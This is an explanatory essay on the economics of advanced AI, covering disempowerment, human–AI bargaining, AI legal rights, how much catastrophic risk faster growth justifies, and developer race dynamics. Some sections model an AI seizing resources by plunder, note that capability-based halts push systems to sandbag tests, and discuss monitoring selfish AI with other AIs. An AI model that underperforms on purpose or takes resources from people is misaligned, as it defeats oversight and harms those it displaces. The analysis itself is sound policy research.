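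The fourth step matters most because it is what would force a well-meaning government to neglect its people. Its strength depends on how much it costs to support them. If the economy grew fivefold, keeping workers' total income at its old level would take 12 percent of national income even if they earned no wages, as the earlier table on redistribution showed. A country that paid this and reinvested the rest would grow more slowly than a rival that paid nothing. Drago and Laine's economic argument can't settle whether the rival could use its lead to conquer or coerce the generous country, because that is a question about war and diplomacy.

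The comparison with oil is also weaker if the AI market is competitive. An oil state collects large profits because nobody can copy its oil fields. If several companies sold equally good models, much of the gain would go to their customers through lower prices, and governments would have to collect tax from many firms and people, as they do now.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a small group of people keeps control. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people as a whole, including those at the top, could lose control without any AI attacking anyone.

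1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human work and thought. Voting and deliberate choice are only part of the reason.
2. AI gradually replaces people as workers, officials, advisers and makers of culture.
3. As it does, these systems lose the built-in pressure to serve people.
4. The losses reinforce one another. Companies run by AI can lobby for laws that suit them, for example, and AI-made media can make those laws popular.
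5. No single step looks like a disaster, so people may not resist until they have too little influence left to reverse it.

A company director who follows an AI's advice because rivals do the same is still formally in charge, but decides very little if ignoring the advice would bankrupt the firm. Replacing the owners or leaders would therefore not solve the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

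Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require a sudden jump in AI ability, but it does require AI to keep spreading. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share the assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is open to question because people would lose their pay before their votes, so a wave of unemployment could bring strikes, bans on AI in some jobs or heavy taxes on it while the public still had influence. The argument is most persuasive if job losses are slow and scattered, like the decline of telephone operators, and less so if they are fast enough to alarm everyone.

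### Replies to both arguments

Pensioners have a lot of political influence although most of them no longer work. Pensions are among the largest items of public spending in rich countries, and politicians rarely dare to cut them. This is good evidence that people can keep political power without being economically useful. But pensioners have the support of working people, who pay the taxes, staff the police and expect to retire themselves. If nobody's work were needed, people would not have that support.

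Constitutions and property rights can also outlast the conditions that produced them. The economist Robin Hanson argues that people could live on income from what they own as long as everyone, AI included, accepted the same law. Rich owners have a reason to support such a law, since a government that seized small savings could seize large ones too. But property rights protect only those who own something, and the poorer half of Americans own almost no shares. The same rich owners may oppose the taxes that everyone else would depend on.

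Norway is a hopeful example of a country handling sudden wealth well. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a capable civil service, and the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden doubts that countries without this history could copy its success. Norway also still needs its people, since about 70 percent of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil. Its experience is therefore a much better guide to managing a windfall than to what happens when a country stops needing workers.

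AI could also strengthen citizens. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a revolt fails when too few people expect others to join. Personal AI assistants could help people organise, check official claims and take a government to court without paying a lawyer. For this reason, Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that answers to individual users. But governments would have the same tools, more compute and records of who was organising. Nobody has good evidence on which side would gain more, and the answer probably depends on whether people can run capable AI that the government or its suppliers can't switch off.

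### Bargaining with AI systems themselves

If AI systems pursued their own goals instead of remaining under human control, people would have to bargain with them as well as with each other. Economists often hope that gains from trade would keep this relationship peaceful, but trade protects the weaker side only if the stronger side does better by trading than by taking what it wants.

Suppose an AI wants a mine's copper, and buying the copper costs $100 million a year. Seizing the mine would cost a one-time $300 million in damage and penalties. Over one year buying is cheaper, but over five years seizure saves $200 million. The owner is safe if penalties are large enough, or if the mine needs a human crew who would stop work after a seizure.

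Mohseni models humans and AI as bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The bargain guarantees each side only what it would have if talks failed, which can be less than it had before the other side existed. An AI could cause such a loss without starting a war, for example by outbidding people for land and energy.

In Mohseni's formula, if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need 20 percent of the total to be as well off as before AI. An AI that doesn't care about people would give up at most what their cooperation adds to its output. If it could produce 70 percent of that output alone, it would give up as much as 30 percent, so a deal could keep people as well off as before. If it could produce 90 percent alone, it would give up at most 10 percent, and people would be worse off. Even in the first case, an AI with strong bargaining power might give people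 only enough to keep them working.

People could also threaten to do damage. If they could destroy 15 percent of the AI's potential output, they could hold out for up to 25 percent in the harder case, which is enough to keep their living standard. But if the AI became ten times as productive and people could do no more damage than before, they could destroy only 1.5 percent of its potential output. Mohseni concludes that people would then keep their living standard only if the AI cared about them.

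How much an AI must care about people to leave them their share of resources depends on how much it wants more for itself. If it always has a use for more, it gives up more by leaving people their share as it becomes more capable, so its concern for them has to be nearly complete. If human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, people need an ever smaller share, and moderate concern is enough. Barnett has argued that an AI that needs nothing from people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, provided that the AI doesn't want their land, energy or materials either.

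Henry Thompson (2025) is more hopeful in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. (He is not the Thompson who criticised Restrepo's model.) He assumes an AI that cares only about resources and is stronger than any government, and looks for reasons it would still restrain itself.

- If several such AIs compete, people can move from one that takes too much to one that takes less.
- If one AI rules alone, it gains by taking part of what people produce each year, because people stop producing when they lose everything.
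- If it can take only once, people can produce just enough to live on, so the AI has to pay in advance for anything more.

Suppose an AI can get 100 units this year and 10 in every later year by plundering people, or 40 every year by taxing them. It prefers to tax if it values a unit next year at more than two-thirds of a unit this year. Thompson thinks a system that can copy itself indefinitely would be that patient. He adds that making AI short-sighted to keep it safe could make plunder more likely.

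The conclusion changes if the AI has a better use for the land and equipment. If it could earn 90 units a year after taking everything, it would gain more from plunder than from a tax of 40 however patient it was, and greater patience would make plunder more attractive. The AI in Thompson's model refrains from plunder because it wants what people produce. He defends this with comparative advantage, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people's output is worth more than the resources they use to produce it. His model is therefore much less reassuring about an AI that doesn't need people than about one that still does.

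### Legal rights for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, propose a way to make trade safer. They argue that AIs now have no legal protection, so people can shut down or change an AI with its own goals at will. As a result, each side does best by disabling the other first, even though the fight would badly harm both.

Suppose each side gets 10 units a year if both keep the peace and 4 if both attack, while a side that attacks alone gets 15 and leaves the other with nothing. If only this year counts, each side gets more by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 4 instead of 10. But if peace brings 10 every year and an attack brings 15 once and then 4 a year, peace is better for a side that values next year's units at more than about 45 percent of this year's.

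Repeated trade requires promises that each side can trust. An AI that can't own anything or sue has no reason to work now for payment later. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring basic claims for harm. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they compare these rights to those that corporations and states already have, which reduce conflict by giving each side more to gain from continued dealing.

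Salib and Goldstein's proposal offers people the least protection against the most capable AI systems, where they need it most. It sets aside these systems, which might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from attacking them. Mohseni adds that as AI becomes independent of people, the gains from trading with them shrink towards zero, and so does the reason to keep the peace. A court can bind a much stronger party only if an even stronger party enforces its rulings, and that enforcer might have to be another AI.

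Property rights for AI systems could also speed up the loss of human economic power, since AI systems that earn and save would come to own more of the economy. *How to Count AIs* discusses AI-run companies that people own, whose profits would at first go to people. But an owner might find that a successful AI works better if it is paid a salary to spend on its own goals. Salib and Goldstein's idea therefore looks most useful for a period in which AI is capable enough to be dangerous but still needs people, though it could also shorten that period.

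### Using leverage while it lasts

A promise that people extract now is worth little if the other party can break it later, whoever that party is. Suppose people and AI each receive 50 units today. If AI development continues, the total grows to 1,000, but people receive only 20 because their bargaining position is weaker. People would do better to stop development, although both sides would be better off continuing if people were guaranteed 60. Mohseni shows that this waste of potential gains disappears if the AI can bind itself in advance. People will get the best terms if they settle them while they can still stop development.

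The same reasoning supports giving people power or ownership before wages collapse. Shares are harder to take back than a basic income, and they could come with voting rights. Constitutional protection helps more if judges, soldiers and officials are still people who might refuse an unlawful order. Governments could therefore keep requiring human consent in the chain of command even after machines could do the work more cheaply, though a country with dangerous rivals would find this hard to sustain.

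Drago and Laine want to spread capable AI widely and to strengthen democratic institutions before AI puts them under strain. They also want defences against AI-enabled catastrophes, partly because fear of such catastrophes gives governments a reason to centralise control. They prefer AI that helps workers, which would keep people economically useful for longer but would only delay the problem if machines could eventually do everything.

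To deal with AI that pursues its own goals, Mohseni recommends that governments track how much the supply of chips, power and labour for AI still depends on people, because capability tests don't measure this. Mohseni also recommends against rules that halt an AI solely because it is capable, since they give every capable system a reason to perform badly on tests. Researchers have already got language models to do this deliberately.

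Monitoring has to make selfish behaviour unprofitable. If well-behaved AI systems leave 20 percent of their resources to people and monitors catch half of those that don't, the penalty must exceed 40 percent of an offender's resources, or the offenders will grow faster. Mohseni advises against using monitors from the same population of AI systems, because such monitors become less reliable as misbehaviour spreads.

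Control over chips and data centres could be the strongest remaining source of human bargaining power, but only a few governments and companies would have it. In one of Mohseni's calculated examples, that group stays better off than before AI until AI is almost independent, while everyone else needs the AI to care about them much earlier. The rest of the population would then have to bargain with the people who control the chips, and would need votes, shares or legal claims that those people could not easily ignore.

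## How much catastrophic risk faster growth could justify

Everyone shares the risk that AI causes a catastrophe, whoever owns the gains. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how much of that risk a single decision-maker who weighs everyone's interests equally should accept in return for faster growth. The figures below come from the 2023 working paper. Jones made up its yearly risks for illustration, so his results show what the answer depends on but do not settle it.

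### What tenfold consumption is worth

Comparing money with lives requires a dollar value for a year of life. American policymakers typically spend up to about $10 million to prevent one death. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life. Jones rounds this to six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000.

How much risk is justified also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility (utility is the satisfaction people get from what they consume). With a curvature of 1, or logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so satisfaction approaches a ceiling as people get richer.

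Set today's consumption at 1 and the satisfaction of being dead at 0. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the two cases are:

- curvature of 1: satisfaction = 6 + ln(consumption)
- curvature of 2: satisfaction = 7 − 1 / consumption

Satisfaction today is 6 under both utility functions. Suppose AI would immediately and permanently raise everyone's consumption tenfold, but with a one-off chance of killing everyone. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival multiplied by the new satisfaction exceeds 6. With logarithmic utility, the new satisfaction is 8.3, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28 percent. With a curvature of 2, the new satisfaction is 6.9, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 13 percent. At that curvature, even unlimited wealth would raise satisfaction only to 7, so no gain in consumption justifies a risk above about 14 percent.

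| Rise in everyone's consumption | Curvature of 1 | Curvature of 2 | Curvature of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Hundredfold | 43% | 14% | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | Any risk short of certainty | 14% | 7.7% |

Jones finds the bottom-left entry unappealing, and most of the economics literature he draws on uses a curvature above 1. If the curvature is above 1, whether AI would make people ten or a thousand times richer hardly affects how much risk to accept.

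The value placed on a year of life matters more. Jones later used a figure of $56,000 for yearly consumption, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years' consumption and raises the highest risk worth accepting for unlimited wealth from 14 to 18 percent. This limit is lower if people would get richer without AI, because they then gain less from it. When Jones allows for growth of 2 percent a year without AI, the limit at a utility curvature of 2 halves to about 7 percent.

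### Running a dangerous machine for a few years

In Jones's main example, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction in every year that people use it. Another year of use raises consumption in all later years by 10 percent. At first, a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, so a 1 percent chance of losing all later years is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption in those years. Using AI for another year is worthwhile until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption.

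With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way is one in three. With a curvature of 2, it takes 4.5 years, consumption rises by 57 percent and the chance of extinction is about 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the loss from even the first year is 12 percent, more than the gain, so the decision-maker should never start.

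Even if AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, the threshold for explosive growth, the decision-maker with a utility curvature of 2 would stop running it after about five years, at a total catastrophic risk of just under 5 percent. With logarithmic utility, the decision-maker would run AI for 80 years and accept a 55 percent risk. How much risk growth can justify therefore depends mainly on how much people value being very rich over being fairly rich.

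### Why longer lives raise the limit

AI might also cure diseases, and extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Jones assumes that 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years, and that AI halves this rate. He also discounts future years by 1 percent a year, after allowing for births. On these assumptions, a future with 1 percent mortality is worth 50 years of life today, and one with 0.5 percent mortality is worth 67. That would justify a catastrophic risk of up to 25 percent, even with no gain in consumption.

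The table shows the highest one-off risk that Jones's decision-maker accepts when AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year.

| Curvature | AI doesn't change death rates | AI halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, medical advances justify nearly all of the tolerated risk. The argument for taking large risks with AI is therefore mostly about health, and it weakens if narrower AI systems that don't threaten anyone's survival could produce the same cures.

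### How much to spend on safety

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), takes the development of AI as given and estimates what reducing the danger is worth. It starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year.

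This amount is the most anyone should pay to remove the risk entirely. Spending might remove much less of the risk, so Jones adds assumptions about how effective it is. In his central case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He finds that it is best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. If the decision-maker also counts one future generation the size of today's population, the figure is 29.5 percent. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with parameter values drawn from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs, and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

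These shares look too high for the risks he assumes. Spending 15.8 percent for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and, in the model, lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The mismatch seems to arise because the March 2025 draft measures the value of life in years of consumption but the cost of safety in ten-year periods. With both in the same units, the best share is zero in the central case, 8.3 percent for a risk of 5 percent, and 15.8 percent for a risk of 10 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent depending on the question, though the questions were not limited to the next ten years. His case for very large spending holds for someone who expects a risk of that size within a decade, but not for someone who expects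 1 percent.

Stanford GSB (2026) reports that Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP on reducing AI risk, or more than $310 billion a year, which is far more than anyone spends now. In slides from February 2026, he calls a third of 1 percent, about $100 billion a year, easy to justify. That is roughly $300 per American a year, or $3,000 over a decade, and it would pay for itself if it cut the risk of death by 0.03 percentage points. Jones has no data on whether researchers could use that much money well.

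### Learning before adopting

All these calculations treat the danger as known. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a society that learns over time how dangerous a technology is. They find that it is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as evidence of safety builds up. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

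For example, a new technology might bring benefits worth 10 this year but have a 10 percent chance of being harmful. Firms that adopt it can't go back. If it is harmful, the harm would be 4 in the first year, grow as fast as the technology improves, and last ten years. If society waits a year, it finds out whether the technology is harmful.

If the technology doesn't improve, the total harm is 40 and the expected harm is 4. Waiting a year would avoid that expected harm but give up benefits of 10, so society should adopt now. If the technology improves by 30 percent a year, the total harm is about 170 and the expected harm is 17, so society should wait. Faster improvement increases the harm from being stuck with a harmful technology, while a year's delay still gives up only this year's benefit.

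The result holds only if people learn something from delay and mistakes are hard to reverse. People learn little from delay if the dangers appear only when a technology is in wide use, which is one reason to adopt gradually instead of waiting for certainty. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt too fast when they don't bear all the damage, and that a single rule for every industry helps but usually isn't enough. Quartz's *The Economic Case for Slowing Down AI* summarises their tentative advice as a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors.

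### Bostrom's risky operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote some of the best-known early warnings about superintelligence, but he now argues that waiting is dangerous too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. The surgery might kill the patient, but without it the disease will, and about 170,000 people die every day. He counts only the interests of people alive now.

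Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, launching raises life expectancy whenever the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent.

This number depends on counting a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as a year of life now. The threshold falls to 69 percent at a discount rate of 1 percent, and to 44 percent at 3 percent, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent even without discounting. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

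His results are less extreme when developers can wait. Safety research lowers the risk over time, but 2.5 percent of people die in each year of delay. The table applies the formula in his appendix to the version without discounting.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
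| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years |

The best wait is longest when the starting risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If research makes almost no progress, waiting does little to reduce the risk, and if it progresses very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after developers have built a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

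The two numbers the argument compares are its weakest part. Nobody knows how fast safety research reduces the risk, or whether anyone could measure the reduction, and the 1,400-year figure assumes that superintelligence would solve ageing almost at once. In Bostrom's own variations, if ordinary medicine lowered death rates without superintelligence, far fewer people would die during the wait, and a patient decision-maker could hold out for a much lower risk.

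### Weak links bring the dangers forward

Jones and Bostrom compare risks and benefits that arrive together, but in practice the risks could come first. Weak links delay the gains from AI, but Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they also make an economy easier to damage, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link.

Under the earlier weak-link formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited software would add only about 2 percent to total output. Losing nine-tenths of an industry the size of software would lower total output by 15 percent, and losing 99 percent of it would lower total output by two-thirds, for as long as the damage lasted.

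An AI could do this kind of harm with only one superhuman skill. Jones gives the example of an AI that is excellent at software but poor at much else. A criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, or, as he adds in an interview, *Our AI Future From Abundance to Apocalypse*, the electric grid. The same AI would do little for growth until machines could also do the slow tasks. The harm is not inevitable, because defenders will have AI too, and banks and power companies keep backups. But his model with Tonetti gives no reason to expect the dangers to arise only after the benefits.

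According to a summary by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, humanity may have time to deal with the risks because explosive growth takes about 75 years to arrive in that model. This reasoning applies to dangers that come with full automation, such as losing control of machines that run everything, but much less to misuse.

Delayed benefits also justify less risk. If the tenfold rise in consumption in the example comes 40 years after the danger, the highest acceptable risk falls from 28 to 15 percent with logarithmic utility and from 13 to 6 percent with a curvature of 2. These figures use Jones's death rate and discount rate of 1 percent each.

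### Who takes the risk and who gains

A patient agrees to an operation, but billions of people would have no say in a launch that could kill them, and they would not all make the same choice. Under Bostrom's formula, if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch once it is down to 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait until it reaches 13 percent. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict in this way, but argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose. Even if an earlier launch would be good for them, that does not replace asking them.

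The poor also have the least to lose in Jones's framework. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the average amount should accept a risk of up to 29 percent for unlimited wealth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept at most 7 percent. But this assumes that the poor person would get the wealth. If average consumption rose tenfold but most people's only doubled, the highest risk worth taking for most people would be about 8 percent, compared with 13 percent if theirs also rose tenfold. With logarithmic utility, it would be 10 percent instead of 28. People whose wages collapsed and who received no transfers would bear the risk without gaining anything. How much risk is worth taking therefore depends on the tax and ownership arrangements that determine who gets the income.

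Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Jones accounts for them through the discount rate, and if AI doesn't lengthen lives, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk towards zero. At a curvature of 2, the highest acceptable risk in exchange for unlimited consumption falls from 7 to 3 percent at the lower discount rate he tests. If AI halves death rates, however, the same change raises the limit to over 90 percent, because all future generations would live longer. This result assumes that people who reject AI today will never find another way to live longer. That is very hard to believe over thousands of years, and if they found one after a century, the case for accepting such a high risk would mostly disappear.

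Bostrom leaves future people out of his analysis. In a preface to the online version of his paper, he warns that the best overall timing also depends on other important factors. One commenter on the LessWrong forum expected readers to ignore such caveats and remember only that acceleration is desirable. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a complicated ethical question and would not endorse this standpoint on its own. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in the present circumstances.

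### Slower is not the same as never

Jones's limits come from comparing AI now with no AI at all, and he acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. Suppose AI could raise consumption tenfold today with a 10 percent risk of extinction, or in ten years with a 2 percent risk. With a curvature of 2, launching today passes Jones's test because the risk is below the 13 percent limit, but waiting is still better. With future years discounted as before, expected satisfaction is 6.6 for launching in ten years, 6.2 for launching today and 6.0 for never launching.

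Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's model (2024) adds the option of pausing while safety improves. His first results on when to pause came from an error in his code, and his correction of August 2025 finds that a pause is best in some of those cases. By contrast, Damon Binder, in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), weighs the risk of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

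Whether slower development is safer depends on how people slow it. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to military programmes or to less careful countries, chips and algorithms could keep improving so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He sees fewer of these dangers when the leading developer uses up its lead over rivals to make its system safer. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is shorter than many of the waits in the table above.

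## Why competition can push developers to deploy unsafely

Jones and Bostrom ask how much risk one careful decision-maker should accept on everyone's behalf. In practice, a company decides when to deploy an AI system, and it bears only part of the harm if the system causes a disaster.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion wants to release a system that has a 2 percent chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion. But the law protects the shareholders' other property, so the most they can lose is the value of their shares. Their expected loss is therefore 2 percent of $1 trillion, or $20 billion. The other $980 billion is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who make the decision.

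If the release adds $100 billion to the company's value, its shareholders gain a net $80 billion on average. If customers gain another $400 billion, the world still loses $500 billion, but the company still has a financial incentive to release. A value of $1 trillion is realistic for a leading developer. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026.

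Externalities can also make a company too cautious. If competition passes most of the benefit of a nearly harmless system on to customers, the developer may not bother to release it, even though doing so would be good for everyone. Companies are biased towards unsafe deployment when the damage they would never pay for is larger than the benefit they can't charge for. Executives would also die in a disaster that killed everyone, which gives them a personal reason for care that the dollar figures miss, but that reason leaves out the value of nearly everyone else's life.

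Rivals make the problem worse. Suppose six months of safety work would cut the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. Waiting saves the company an expected $10 billion and the world an expected $500 billion. Without competitors, the delay might cost the company $5 billion in postponed profit, so it would wait. But if a rival would use the six months to take customers worth $50 billion, the company would release the system now.

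### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If that level is 0.4, there is a 60 percent chance of disaster, however careful the losing teams were.

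A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, but when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra 0.01 chance of disaster in the 1 in n cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at:

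s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If every team can see every other team's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up:

s = lead / e, up to a maximum of 1

At full enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.3 can sustain a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the leader took more precautions, the runner-up would do better to drop some of its own and overtake.

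The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from the formulas with μ = 2, so capability can vary by twice as much as a team gains from dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

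The risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Surprisingly, it also rises when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them, and favour technical approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage.

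Some of these results can reverse. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can make the race safer. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

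The percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues don't fit the model to data and they assume that dropping every precaution makes disaster certain. In their model, nobody can sue the winner, customers don't care about safety, teams can't make binding agreements, and every precaution slows a team down. The model is most useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, and for showing that, whatever the numbers, careful teams can't protect anyone if a careless team wins.

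### Why faster growth raises the stakes

If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent, the first will be about ten times as large after a decade. At these rates, even a short delay leaves a lasting gap. A country that moves from 3 to 30 percent growth six months after its rival will be about 11 percent smaller than the rival from then on, if both keep growing at 30 percent. If AI only raised growth from 2 to 3 percent, the same delay would leave a gap of about half a percent.

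Jones found that, under the assumptions most economists make, larger gains hardly raise the risk that a single decision-maker should accept. But when two governments are rivals, each may fear that a country ten times its size could dictate terms to it, so it cares about relative size even if its people are already rich. The race model represents this fear as greater enmity. Faster growth can therefore lead countries to take more risk without making more risk worth taking.

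Companies are competing for a share of the $50 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year. Quartz reports that Amodei, in an essay, described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap". Even if tasks that resist automation hold growth back for decades, investors and governments who expect a boom will still race for it.

### The AI Layoff Trap

Competition can also push firms to use AI too quickly even when the AI is safe. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, study firms that replace workers who are also customers. A firm that automates a job keeps the whole saving, but the loss of the worker's spending is spread across every firm in the market.

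Suppose a worker earns $100 for a job that an AI can do for $30, so a firm saves $70 by automating it. The worker replaces 30 percent of the lost wage with other income and spends half of any income in this market, so each automated job reduces the firms' combined sales by $35. With ten equal firms, the one that automates loses only $3.50 of those sales. The cost of integrating AI into the business rises from almost nothing for the first job to $100 for the last. Each firm therefore automates until integrating the next job would cost more than $66.50, which is the $70 saving minus its own $3.50 in lost sales.

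| Firms in the market | Share of jobs each automates | Extra profit per original job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.13 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.59 |
| 10 | 66.5% | $1.16 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 |

A market with many firms automates twice as much as would be best for the firms themselves. The extra profit disappears, and owners and workers both lose. Every firm can foresee this, but automating 66.5 percent of jobs is the most profitable choice for each of ten firms whatever the other nine do, so each would have an incentive to break a promise to hold back.

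Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies in the model. A basic income or a tax on capital income doesn't change a firm's decision about whether to automate each job. Retraining workers and giving them shares narrow the gap without closing it, and bargaining between firms fails because each firm would break the deal. A tax on every automated job works if it equals the lost sales the firm ignores, which is $31.50 with ten firms. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the lost sales and eventually the tax.

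The argument is sound for one market but harder to apply to a whole economy. In the basic model, owners spend nothing in the market where they earn their profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and find that the gap remains, but owners' spending on data centres and robot factories can also replace much of what workers no longer buy. Workers as a group may not have less to spend, either. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, total pay in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention firms that have cut staff because of AI, including the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees, but these cuts don't show that firms are automating too much.

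A monopolist in this model stops at the efficient level because it bears the whole loss of sales. That result doesn't carry over to catastrophes, because a developer can't lose more than it is worth. A developer with no rivals would have no reason to hurry, but if it were worth $1 trillion, it would still count only $20 billion of a $1 trillion expected loss.

### What holds developers back

Developers have a commercial reason to prevent failures that hurt their customers, because a bank will drop an AI that leaks its records or deletes its files. That reason is much weaker when the harm falls on someone else, such as when an AI helps a stranger make a weapon.

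Concern for their reputation may push developers toward safer practices. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers can compete on safety in a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The effect is plausible because a few hundred researchers can choose where to work, but the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but worries that candidates may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that a developer that tries to lead on safety by leading on capability speeds up the capability race as well as the safety race, a tension Amodei acknowledges.

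Liability works well for damage that a company can afford. If a company worth $1 trillion ran a 2 percent risk of a $100 billion accident, it would expect to pay the full expected damage of $2 billion. Any damage beyond $1 trillion would cost the company nothing extra. Amodei thinks society needs both liability and regulation. He wants developers to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and he doesn't want compliance with AI laws to protect them from lawsuits. Under this rule, a developer that took reasonable care and still caused harm would owe nothing, even if it could afford to pay.

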